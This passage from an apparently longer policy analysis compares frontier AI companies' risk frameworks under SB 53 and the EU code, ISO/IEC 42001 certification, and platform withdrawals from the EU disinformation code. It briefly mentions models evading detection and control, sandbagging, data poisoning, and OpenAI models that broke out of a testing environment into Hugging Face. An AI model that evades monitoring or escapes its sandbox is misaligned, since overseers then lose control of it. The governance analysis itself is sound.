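| Cyber offence | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | None stated |
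| CBRN | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | No nuclear or radiological tiers |
| Loss of control | Matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control | Exploratory, except for self-improvement |
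| Harmful manipulation | – | – | Exploratory, with no tiers |

The cyber and biological tiers closely follow the high and critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still sets no threshold for nuclear risks, although SB 53 and the EU code both list nuclear and radiological weapons. It repeats its earlier reasons for not setting one and promises more research.

Loss of control is a real addition because the Preparedness Framework lists long-range autonomy and sandbagging as research categories without levels, while here OpenAI had to describe what increasing danger would look like. The result is rough because Tier 2 combines expert-level work with the ability to evade detection, which makes it unclear where to put a model that evades monitoring well but falls short of an expert at everything else.

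### Whether the manipulation entry has any force

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. This definition is broader than anything in SB 53 and covers the political harm that OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm leaves out. But OpenAI writes that while it currently estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, it is "still in the early stages" of finding an approach to manipulation. It names no test for manipulation and no level of ability that would trigger a safeguard.

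The gap affects decisions about release. Before OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after mitigation, it reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin, but it has published no tier for manipulation. The EU code requires measurable tiers for each of its four risks, so this entry appears to fall short. OpenAI could reply that the document is only the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. The full version may contain more, since the manipulation section refers to "this risk tier" without listing one. Even so, OpenAI admits that it does not yet estimate the risk.

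OpenAI's reason for the gap is that monitoring after release, rather than testing beforehand, may be the best way to deal with these risks. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation consists of many ordinary-looking posts, and the fake accounts behind them are easier to spot when the model is in use than in tests before release. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used its model Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic found this by observing how people used the model, and responded by gathering its scattered rules on deception into a new section.

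But monitoring can begin only after release, so it cannot help a company decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), published two months before OpenAI's document, had also set out a way to test for the risk by measuring both how a model tries to manipulate people and how this affects them. More attempts at manipulation did not necessarily have more effect, so counting manipulative tactics in a model's output is a poor guide to harm. Results also varied with the subject and the country. This gives OpenAI some support, since one score before release would miss a lot, but it is a reason to run several tests in realistic settings rather than none.

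OpenAI is not alone in this difficulty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), a template for companies that need a framework under the EU code, has worked-out tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For manipulation, it has a bracketed note that someone should define a measurable tier. METR probably left this tier undefined because nobody had a good threshold to offer. It does not sell models, so a commercial interest in an easy rule does not explain the omission.

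The same template also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. It omits radiological ones because even a successful attack would probably kill relatively few people, a reason OpenAI and Meta do not give. This reasoning suits a threshold based on deaths, like METR's, but is weaker under SB 53, because contaminating a city centre could cause more than $1 billion in damage with few casualties.

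### Anthropic's two frameworks

In August 2025, before California passed SB 53, Anthropic had thresholds only for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and was still studying cybersecurity. In December it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

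Anthropic's announcement lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said the framework used a system of tiers to assess models against these risks. Cyber offence, previously a subject of study, thus became a tiered category within a few months of the law. The announcement does not mention manipulation. SB 53 doesn't list it either, but the EU code, which Anthropic had already signed, does.

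A later summary of Anthropic's commitments, dated 23 July 2026, adds harmful manipulation to the risks that its compliance framework covers. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their frameworks, counted four versions of the framework between December and July, so Anthropic probably added the entry in one of the later three. The timing suggests that EU law was the reason, because the European Commission could enforce its rules from 2 August. The summary describes a tiered system for all the listed risks, which would go further than OpenAI does on manipulation.

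Anthropic removed cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary scaling policy in February 2026, when the compliance framework already covered all of them. It has not restored them to the voluntary policy, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

In the December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic's own case partly supports this. Someone who read only its scaling policy would think the company had stopped assessing cyber risk, but it had a legal reason to continue. Coverage under the law is not interchangeable with coverage under the scaling policy, though. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow the policy, so the August report had no cyber chapter.

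Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of legislative proposals published in June, asks governments to make developers test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It omits manipulation, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. It includes offensive cyber operations although Anthropic's own voluntary policy has no threshold for them, which fits the company's argument that it should not have to accept burdens that its rivals avoid. The proposals would also lower California's computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, and they raise the possibility of a threshold based on capabilities, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

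### How much the law changed the lists

The table compares California's list with the four company documents. "Threshold" and "tiers" mean the company has set capability levels, and a dash means the domain is absent.

| Domain | SB 53 | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Threshold | Tiers | Threshold | Listed |
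| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research | Named, no tiers | – | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Only if unsupervised | Threshold | Tiers | – | Listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Research | Mostly exploratory tiers | Threshold | Listed |
| Manipulation | – | – | Named, no tiers | – | Listed by July 2026 |
| Automated AI research | – | Threshold | Within loss of control | Threshold | – |
| Discrimination | – | – | – | – | – |

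Both companies leave manipulation off the list of risks they choose themselves but include it when the law sets the list. A selection effect would produce this pattern, and the comparison is stronger evidence than the differences between companies in earlier sections. Cohere and Google DeepMind may differ because they disagree about the science, but such disagreement presumably doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI's own two documents. Those differ because OpenAI chose a high bar for severity in one and had to accept a much broader definition of risk in the other.

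A more innocent explanation is that a company with two frameworks doesn't need to repeat every risk in both, and OpenAI says that its two together describe its practices. This could explain why Anthropic dropped cyber and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy two months after publishing its compliance framework. It cannot explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the EU published the final code and more than a year before OpenAI had a compliance framework, which left the risk outside any OpenAI framework in the meantime.

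A required list also adds less than the number of its entries suggests. OpenAI's governance framework names all four risks in the EU code but has tiers for only three, and only the cyber offence tiers are neither exploratory nor confined to part of the domain. For manipulation, the framework gives a definition and a promise of research. If OpenAI had simply been hiding a well-understood risk, we would expect the legal requirement to have produced a finished set of tests. Their absence suggests that immature science is part of the explanation, alongside the company's choice of what to work on.

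Both companies' voluntary frameworks include a threshold for automated AI research, a risk that California's law omits. Neither company lists discrimination in any of the four documents, and no law in this comparison requires them to. Anthropic says it studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside its frameworks, but it lists no thresholds for that work in its summary.

### Who can check a required entry

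California relies mostly on what companies disclose. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a little harsh, since large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 15 days. But the state can't tell from these summaries and reports whether a company's entry for a risk is weak.

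Outsiders also have trouble seeing when an entry changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from the companies' own accounts of the revisions, which did not mention 30% of the changes even in general terms. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification within 30 days, but not to list each change.

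Changes to Anthropic's compliance framework, which has legal force, are harder to trace than changes to its voluntary policy. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the voluntary policy online, most of the recent ones with every edit marked. According to Zhu, it publishes a list of changes to the compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the list against them.

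Independent assessment could help, but legislators have hesitated to require it. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required independent assessment, and that New York removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Illinois's SB 315 does require independent assessment.

The effect of the Illinois rule will depend on what standard the evaluators use. If they check only whether a company follows its own framework, OpenAI could pass on manipulation by monitoring its users as it has promised, because it has set no manipulation threshold that a model could cross. Evaluators may have no reason to check manipulation at all, since Illinois, like California, does not list it among its catastrophic risks.

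## ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

Independent auditors already check AI companies under a voluntary international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. A company seeking certification must compare its precautions with a list of 38 reference controls and justify leaving any out. A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it in check, such as a policy, a test or a log. Because the list consists of controls, the company still decides which risks they should protect against.

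### What the certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It applies to the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation manages its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is a national edition identical to the international text. The standard requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, provide resources and review the results. The organisation must also assess its risks, audit itself and correct failures. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be or require models to pass any particular test.

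An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate belongs to an organisation, not to a model. Microsoft has one for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists information-security and privacy certificates for its own products, but none under ISO/IEC 42001. A customer can use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's certified system or buy it from OpenAI without that certificate. The model has the same abilities either way, though the safeguards around it may differ.

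Company announcements can blur the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying how models behave. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which fairly describes what an auditor examines. But it also named "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as a key element, which readers could easily take as a finding about the models. Auditors tend to be more careful. EY CertifyPoint (2026) warns on a quality-management certificate for Google Cloud that, because auditors work from samples, the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified".

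A certificate also does not show that a company obeys the law. European standards bodies have adopted the text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), but BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

### From the risk assessment to the statement

Clause 6.1 of the standard sets out how a company gets from its risks to its controls:

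1. **Set criteria.** The company decides how to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. **Assess the risks.** It identifies risks that could help or hinder its own AI objectives. It then estimates their consequences for the company, individuals and societies and, where applicable, their likelihood.
3. **Choose a treatment.** It decides what to do about the risks, for example reduce or accept them, and works out which controls this requires.
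4. **Compare the controls with Annex A.** It checks its controls against the 38 in this annex, to make sure that it has not missed a necessary one. It can also add controls of its own.
5. **Write the statement of applicability.** It lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded.
6. **Obtain approval.** The responsible managers approve a treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

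The company must also carry out an impact assessment of how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. This partly corrects a weakness in step 2, where the search for risks starts from the company's own objectives. A company whose objectives are accuracy and customer satisfaction might otherwise have little reason to ask how a model could affect people who never use it.

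The 38 controls fall into nine groups:

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess a system's possible effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system and by what criteria |
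| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Ensure that people use a system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

Most of the controls require a company to define, document or assess something, but leave the content to the company. The testing control, for example, does not specify what to test for or what result is good enough. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". This is true in that Annex A is a reference list, but a company has to justify leaving out any control on it.

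### All 38 controls and a missing risk

Comparing its controls with Annex A can show a developer that it has left out a control, but not that it has left out a risk. Suppose a developer's risk assessment lists wrong answers, data leaks, outages and biased output. The developer marks all 38 controls as applicable and implements them. It tests the model for accuracy and bias, releases it only after it passes, monitors errors and keeps logs. The assessment doesn't mention that the model might help a novice make a pathogen, so none of these controls has to address that risk. An auditor could still find every control working as the developer described.

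The best counterargument is that the impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse. Nearly all the company frameworks mention biological weapons, so a frontier developer could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable, and a knowledgeable auditor might object if the assessment left it out. But the standard doesn't list the misuses a company should foresee, so the argument is stronger for well-known dangers than for new ones, and it depends on the auditor knowing the field.

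Annex B, the standard's guidance on how to carry out the controls, is more specific about some harms that most company frameworks leave out, including election interference, deepfakes that cause unrest, and bias in criminal justice. It recommends that companies analyse how people could misuse their systems and how the systems could reinforce historical biases. However, companies do not have to say in the statement of applicability which parts of this guidance they have ignored.

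Annex C lists 11 objectives that a company might adopt, including fairness, privacy, safety and security. It also lists seven sources of risk, such as poor data and a high level of automation. Neither list explicitly includes weapons, cyber offence or loss of control, and a company can choose freely from both.

The standard therefore covers none of the four risks in the EU code of practice, because it does not commit a company to assess any of them by name. This is reasonable for most users of the standard, which applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A hospital with a scheduling tool does not need to test whether the tool could help someone make nerve agents. The gap matters when a frontier developer offers the certificate as evidence that it manages its risks comprehensively. Anthropic had been certified for a year when it removed cyber operations and nuclear and radiological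 weapons from its scaling policy in February 2026, and no control in Annex A would have required it to keep them.

### An invented statement with three exclusions

Imagine a company that trains a language model and sells access to other businesses. Its statement of applicability includes 35 controls and excludes three.

| Excluded control | What the control requires | The company's reason | What may go unseen |
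|---|---|---|---|
| A.7.5, data provenance | A process for recording where data came from | Nobody can trace billions of web pages | Dangerous or planted text in the training data |
| A.8.3, external reporting | A way for interested parties to report harm | Customers handle complaints from the public | Harm to people who are not customers |
| A.9.4, intended use | Ensuring that people use the system as intended | Customers use the model and the company only supplies it | Misuse by customers or staff |

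Suppose a test after release shows that the model is unexpectedly good at laboratory work with viruses. Without provenance records, the developers would struggle to identify the sources that taught it this and remove them before training the next model. They would also find it harder to trace data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to change how a model behaves. The company would still have some of this information, because other controls require it to document how it acquired and selected its data. An auditor should still be sceptical of the reason given, because it shows that the control is difficult, not that it is unnecessary.

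Excluding external reporting would matter most for harm that is spread across many organizations, with few cases at each. If biased recruitment tools built on the model led each employer to wrongly reject one minority applicant a year, no employer would receive more than one complaint a year. Only the developer could see the pattern, but it has given applicants no way to contact it. The company keeps another control, on reporting concerns, but the guidance for it is about employees and contractors.

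Without the control on intended use, the company might miss a customer who runs fake political accounts. It would still have to monitor the model's performance and log events while the model is in use, but it could do both without looking for misuse. This would be a serious loss for manipulation, because OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be the best way to address that risk. The company's reason for excluding the control is also probably false. If its own staff write code with the model, the company is a user as well as a supplier, and an auditor could learn this by interviewing a few engineers.

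Some exclusions would change little. If the company also excluded the control on societal impacts, it would still have to assess them, because the standard's main text is mandatory and requires an impact assessment.

### The choice of scope

Before a company considers any controls, it decides which parts of its business the management system covers. Clause 4.3 requires it to take account of its circumstances and the needs of interested parties, and to document the scope. It can certify one division or one product. If the scope covers only part of a larger entity, "organization" in the standard means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run that part.

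A developer could certify the service it sells to businesses and leave out the researchers who train the models. Narrowing the scope in this way can leave much more unexamined than excluding a control. The developer must justify each control it excludes, but its statement of applicability need not explain why each product or team is outside the scope. A certificate limited to customer products might not cover a testing environment like the one from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

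Large companies have drawn the boundaries of their certifications differently. MSECB's *SAP SE ISO 42001 Certificate* (2025) has one of the broadest scopes. It covers AI that the German software company SAP uses internally and in its products, as well as AI it supplies through them. Google Cloud names Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, but does not mention the training of the Gemini models. Microsoft has certified products in batches, starting with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Bell (2025) announced their certification in March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* covers its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers customers to the certificate for the list of Amazon cloud services in scope.

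The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish from the company's public descriptions. Its announcement refers only to "our AI management system". Anthropic lists the certificate on a support page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of its consumer products elsewhere, but this does not prove that consumer products are outside the scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that Anthropic has an entry under the standard but gives no scope.

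### Which controls companies exclude

Large AI companies rarely publish their statements of applicability, so no one can tally which controls they exclude. SAP publishes one, which it describes as an outline of the controls and policies in its AI management system, benchmarked against Annex A. But one software company's choices would not show which controls model developers usually exclude.

Other companies publish less. Google Cloud points readers to a public register for its certificate and tells potential customers to ask its sales staff for more information. Anthropic makes its certificate available through its Trust Center and takes requests for its compliance documents. The standard permits this because it requires companies to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

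Publishing a statement of applicability seems feasible. SAP does it, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* has a document labelled "ISO SoA", the usual abbreviation. OpenAI's document presumably belongs to its security and privacy certificates, because the portal lists no AI management certificate. A company might reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could still publish the list of excluded controls with a short reason for each.

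Published statements might also show which risks a company has identified, because a note to the standard's definition says that the statement must reflect all of them, along with the controls for them. Outsiders could then compare these risks with those in the company's safety framework. They still couldn't tell whether the company had considered and rejected a missing risk or had never thought of it.

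The only available indication of how common exclusions are comes from *AIMS Statement of Applicability*, a help page from the compliance vendor Strike Graph. In it, Micah says it is highly likely that most companies will find at least one control inapplicable. This is an expectation about customers in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers.

SAP's certificate usefully identifies the exact version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The current certificate refers to version 1.5, dated 10 March 2026, whereas the one that SAP (2025) listed earlier referred to version 1.4, dated 28 July 2025. Outsiders can see that the statement changed in less than eight months. This is a modest safeguard against the unannounced revisions that Zhu found in safety frameworks, although outsiders cannot tell from a version number whether SAP added or removed anything.

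### What an auditor can and cannot check

A company seeking certification has to persuade an auditor that its exclusions are justified. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic and AWS. Auditors first spend a day or two reviewing the design of the management system, including its policies and documents. They then spend one to three weeks interviewing staff and collecting evidence that the system and its controls work. The company must deal with any failures before it receives the certificate, which lasts three years. Shorter audits follow in the second and third years, and a full one in the fourth.

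The need to satisfy an auditor limits what a company can exclude. Micah advises customers to leave out a control only if they are confident they can convince their assessor. But no outsider had to approve Cohere's reasons for leaving biological weapons and autonomy out of its safety framework, and most of the twelve companies barely justify their exclusions. If the invented developer claimed that it did not use its own model, an auditor could reject the claim. A company that made an equally weak claim in a safety framework would face criticism at worst.

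When a company excludes a control, an auditor mainly checks the exclusion against the company's own risk assessment. The standard's first example of a reason for excluding a control is that the risk assessment did not find it necessary. If a developer never considers influence operations, monitoring customers for fake accounts may look unnecessary, and excluding it will seem justified. The auditor could challenge the risk assessment itself, but would have no list of required risks to cite.

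Later audits may not correct this. Sigman writes that the shorter audits focus on clauses 8 to 10, which cover operation, evaluation and improvement, and on a sample of the Annex A controls. Clause 8 requires companies to repeat their risk assessments, so a new risk could appear then. But the method for finding risks is in clause 6, which gets less attention until the full audit in the fourth year.

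The auditor's independence is also limited, because the company chooses and hires the audit firm. Accreditation provides some protection, since every year an outside body observes the accredited firm at work and reviews its methods and the competence of its staff. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with a certificate before ISO had published the final standard, and he advises companies to use only accredited firms. Specific requirements for firms that certify AI management systems came in July 2025, with the standard listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot already had their certificates by then, so their first audits took place under more general rules.

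An auditor can demand evidence that the public never sees, but if the auditor accepts a poor reason in a confidential statement, nobody else can object. No auditor examined the reasons in Cohere's published framework, but anyone can read them and point out that there is published research on biological risk. If a company published its statement of applicability, both auditors and the public could examine its reasons.

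A developer could use the same format for risks by going through a reference list of risk domains, stating whether it assesses each one and giving a reason for every exclusion. An outside assessor would have to accept those reasons. The EU code comes fairly close, but it does not explicitly require a reason for each risk a signatory rejects. Meta's section on emerging risks gives reasons for a few of its omissions, but no one outside Meta has to accept them. If this format had been required, OpenAI would have had to defend its removal of persuasion to an assessor, and Anthropic would have had to explain why it dropped cyber offence.

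## The EU disinformation code, where signatories pick commitments

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is a public list of measures against false and misleading content online. Each signatory publishes which measures it accepts and why it declines others, so outsiders can count its choices. In January 2025, as the EU prepared to give those choices legal force by bringing the code under the Digital Services Act, the large platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted.

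### How a signatory chooses its measures

The code dates from 2018, and its signatories wrote a much stronger version in 2022. The 2022 version had 44 commitments and 128 measures, according to *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a study by Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that has signed the code. A commitment is a general aim, such as making political advertisements recognisable, and its measures are the steps towards it. The current version has 43 commitments and 128 measures, according to the Transparency Centre's *The Code*. The dropped commitment was a promise by the largest platforms to pay for independent audits, which the Digital Services Act now requires.

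Signatories to the 2022 version of the code decide which commitments they sign up to, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) commits signatories to accepting everything "relevant and pertinent" to their services and to explaining in a subscription document why any measure they decline is not. They may later drop measures that cease to be "relevant, pertinent and practicable", again with reasons. Oddly, a company can therefore drop a measure because it is no longer practicable, but can't decline one at the start for being impracticable.

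A company that wants to change its choices must first discuss the change with a task-force of signatories, media regulators and researchers. The Commission chairs the task-force, which has no veto. The public sees the company's reasons but nobody has to approve them, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 a company needs an auditor to accept its reasons for exclusions and the public rarely sees those reasons. A signatory can also leave the code, as X did in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

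### What the platforms dropped in January 2025

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including disinformation. Signatories amended the code in October 2024 so that the EU could recognise it under this law. They could revise their subscription documents before the Commission assessed them, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all did.

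Democracy Reporting International compared the 2022 and 2025 documents for eleven services that these four companies own. It counted 132 items, made up of the 128 measures and four commitments that have no separate measures. The companies accepted an average of 76.8 items per service in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a fall of 31%. The table combines the three areas that cover how the code is run.

| Area | Items | Average accepted, 2022 | Average accepted, 2025 | Change |
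|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 12 | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 28 | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 14 | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising next to or containing disinformation | 13 | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 25 | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Manipulative behaviour, including AI content | 7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running the code | 33 | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
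| **Total** | **132** | **76.8** | **52.8** | **−31%** |

The overall figure understates the change, because a quarter of the items cover tasks such as maintaining a website and attending meetings. Without those items, the average fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. For example, Google still accepts 42 items for its advertising service, but only nine of them concern advertising.

Platforms that sign up to the fact-checking measures agree to pay independent fact-checkers fairly, use their work across the EU and give them data on its effects. Google and Microsoft dropped all of these measures, while Facebook and Instagram each kept nine of the twelve and TikTok kept eight. Google, Microsoft and TikTok also dropped every measure on political advertising, while Facebook and Instagram each kept 21 of 28. All the platforms dropped a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet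 researchers seeking access to platform data.

Microsoft made the deepest cuts, from 99 items to 47 for LinkedIn and from 75 to 33 for Bing. TikTok cut 37% of its items, and Facebook and Instagram each cut about 15%.

Democracy Reporting International campaigns for strict enforcement, but anyone can repeat its count from the published documents, and Google's document gives the same totals. The group's written summary is less exact, because it lists trustworthiness indicators, which are ratings of how reliable a source is, among the areas TikTok withdrew from. TikTok (2025) stated that it had never accepted six of the seven measures on these indicators, and it kept the seventh.

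### The measures on AI-generated content

Commitment 15 applies to signatories that develop or operate AI systems and spread AI-generated content through their services. Under its first measure, platforms should have policies to counter manipulative uses of AI that generates or alters content, for example by detecting such content and warning users. Under the second, they should ensure that their moderation algorithms are trustworthy and respect users' rights.

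Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok kept both measures. LinkedIn probably did too, since Democracy Reporting International reports no withdrawal and its totals are consistent with LinkedIn keeping both. Bing dropped both, although the Commission had begun an enforcement process against it in 2024 over risks that included generative AI and deepfakes. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the idea that companies drop measures because they are irrelevant. Meta (2025) and TikTok, however, specified that audits of this commitment should not examine whether they comply with the AI Act.

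Commitment 20, on tools that show where digital content came from, has fared worse, with Google, Meta and TikTok all declining it. Google (2025) argued that the negotiators had encouraged signatories to accept it but had not expected them to. TikTok considered the tools too new, but said it had been the first in its industry to implement C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Signatories were familiar with the subject. An email in the House Judiciary Committee's *Disinformation Code Exhibits* (2026) shows a working group planning to discuss C2PA and the detection of AI-generated disinformation in June 2024.

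LinkedIn accepted Commitment 20 but later withdrew, objecting that it would have to develop technology instead of using other people's. Democracy Reporting International rejects this reading because the code names C2PA as an example. LinkedIn's reading is right about the first measure, which asks signatories to "develop technology solutions", but wrong about the second, which asks them only to join or support initiatives such as C2PA.

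### Whether the measures had stopped fitting

The platforms mainly defend their choices by arguing that services differ. Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025) says there is no "one size fits all approach". That is often true. Some measures apply only to fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. YouTube can notify its users when it demotes their content, but Google Search cannot do the same for most website owners because they have no account with it. WhatsApp accepts only 30 of the code's 132 items, but much of the code concerns public posts and advertisements rather than private messages. No service could sensibly accept every item, so each should be judged against fewer than 132.

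But this defence better explains why a company would refuse a measure than why it would drop one it had already accepted. A company that accepted a measure in 2022 presumably judged it relevant, and under the code's rule something should have changed before the company dropped it.

| Reason for dropping a measure | Example | Had the fit changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The service is ending | Google decided to stop selling political advertising in the EU | Yes, but Google had not yet completed its exit |
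| The platform bans the activity | TikTok prohibits political advertising | No, the ban was not new |
| A law covers the subject | Meta expected new EU rules to make a shared definition of political advertising redundant | Partly |
| The data are missing | Meta kept its rules on who may earn advertising revenue but could not supply the required figures | No |
| An audit would be complicated | Meta kept its safeguards against viral disinformation but dropped the measure on them | No |
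| Other methods exist | Google offers users other ways to check facts, which it did not name | No |
| The risk does not justify it | LinkedIn considered fact-checking measures disproportionate | Doubtful |

Google has the best case for opting out, but even a ban on political advertising needs a definition of what it prohibits. Commitment 5 asks platforms to state how far they permit or prohibit political advertising, so it also applies to platforms that ban it. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok did promise to keep trying to publish enforcement figures.

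LinkedIn's reason conflicts with its own 2024 risk assessment. In that assessment, LinkedIn rated election misinformation and related risks as high and listed working with external fact-checkers as one of the ways it reduced them.

Meta dropped several measures but said that it would continue the underlying work. The measures therefore still fitted its services, and it withdrew a promise that others could check. It also cited its fact-checking programme as a reason for declining or dropping measures under four other commitments. In the same document, it put that programme under review because it might adopt Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. If Meta ends the programme in the EU, that reason will no longer apply.

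Some withdrawals correct mistakes, however, such as TikTok's withdrawal from a measure for companies that buy advertising. TikTok had explained in January that it does not buy advertising for others, but its *Report March 2025* (2025) still listed the measure as one it had signed.

Some of the promises had also had little effect in practice. Mündges and Park (2024) examined the platforms' first reports under the 2022 code in *But did they really?*, which Democracy Reporting International cites as evidence of partial compliance and significant gaps. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) compared platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers across 21 EU countries. She rated cooperation with fact-checkers as partial at Meta, Google and TikTok and low at Microsoft. Respondents reported 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram and none with LinkedIn. LinkedIn's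 withdrawal may therefore have affected fact-checkers less than the number of dropped measures suggests.

### The code under the Digital Services Act

The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, about three weeks after the Commission published the shorter lists. The endorsement took effect on 1 July. Independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have chosen. If an auditor finds a failure, the platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations. But the platforms supply the audit benchmarks, and Meta wrote that it would define its own benchmarks and thresholds beforehand.

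Google has linked its withdrawals to the code's move under the Act, and LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges". Democracy Reporting International finds the argument about legal risk weak, because the code is more specific than the Act and so better suited to audits. That is a good argument for regulators, but a company may see a risk in specific promises because they are easier to prove broken.

Politics may have contributed. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, and Democracy Reporting International expected the new US administration to press for weaker digital rules. Political pressure would help to explain the cuts to fact-checking, but it is a less convincing explanation for dropping technical items. For example, according to Microsoft's *September 2025 Report* (2025), Bing no longer subscribes to the measures for developing indicators of whether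 the code reduces disinformation.

In 2026 the European Commission published the first platform reports since the change, covering July to December 2025. It called the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of compliance for the platforms that adhere to it. Botan, writing in July 2026, wants mandatory rules to gradually replace voluntary cooperation with fact-checkers.

### What carries over to AI safety commitments

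Public reasons are useful even when nobody has to approve them. Critics could compare LinkedIn's reason with its risk assessment because LinkedIn had published both. Anthropic gave no specific reason for removing cyber offence from its scaling policy, and a rule requiring public reasons would have obliged it to give one. But Google's unexplained reference to "other methods" shows that companies can meet such a rule with very little explanation unless someone has the power to reject poor answers.

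California's SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, which can also give them a reason to promise less. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI guards against this because signatories cannot drop individual risks from the four it makes compulsory.

When one company withdraws from a commitment, it can weaken another company's promise. TikTok kept its fact-checking measures only on condition that similar services did the same, and YouTube dropped all of those measures the same month. OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax its safeguards when a rival lacks them could have a similar effect.

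The percentages do not apply to AI safety commitments, because signatories to the disinformation code choose measures against one broad risk, whereas AI developers choose which risks to assess. A platform that rejects every fact-checking measure must still assess disinformation under the Digital Services Act. In many countries, no law requires an AI developer to assess a risk that it leaves out of its framework.

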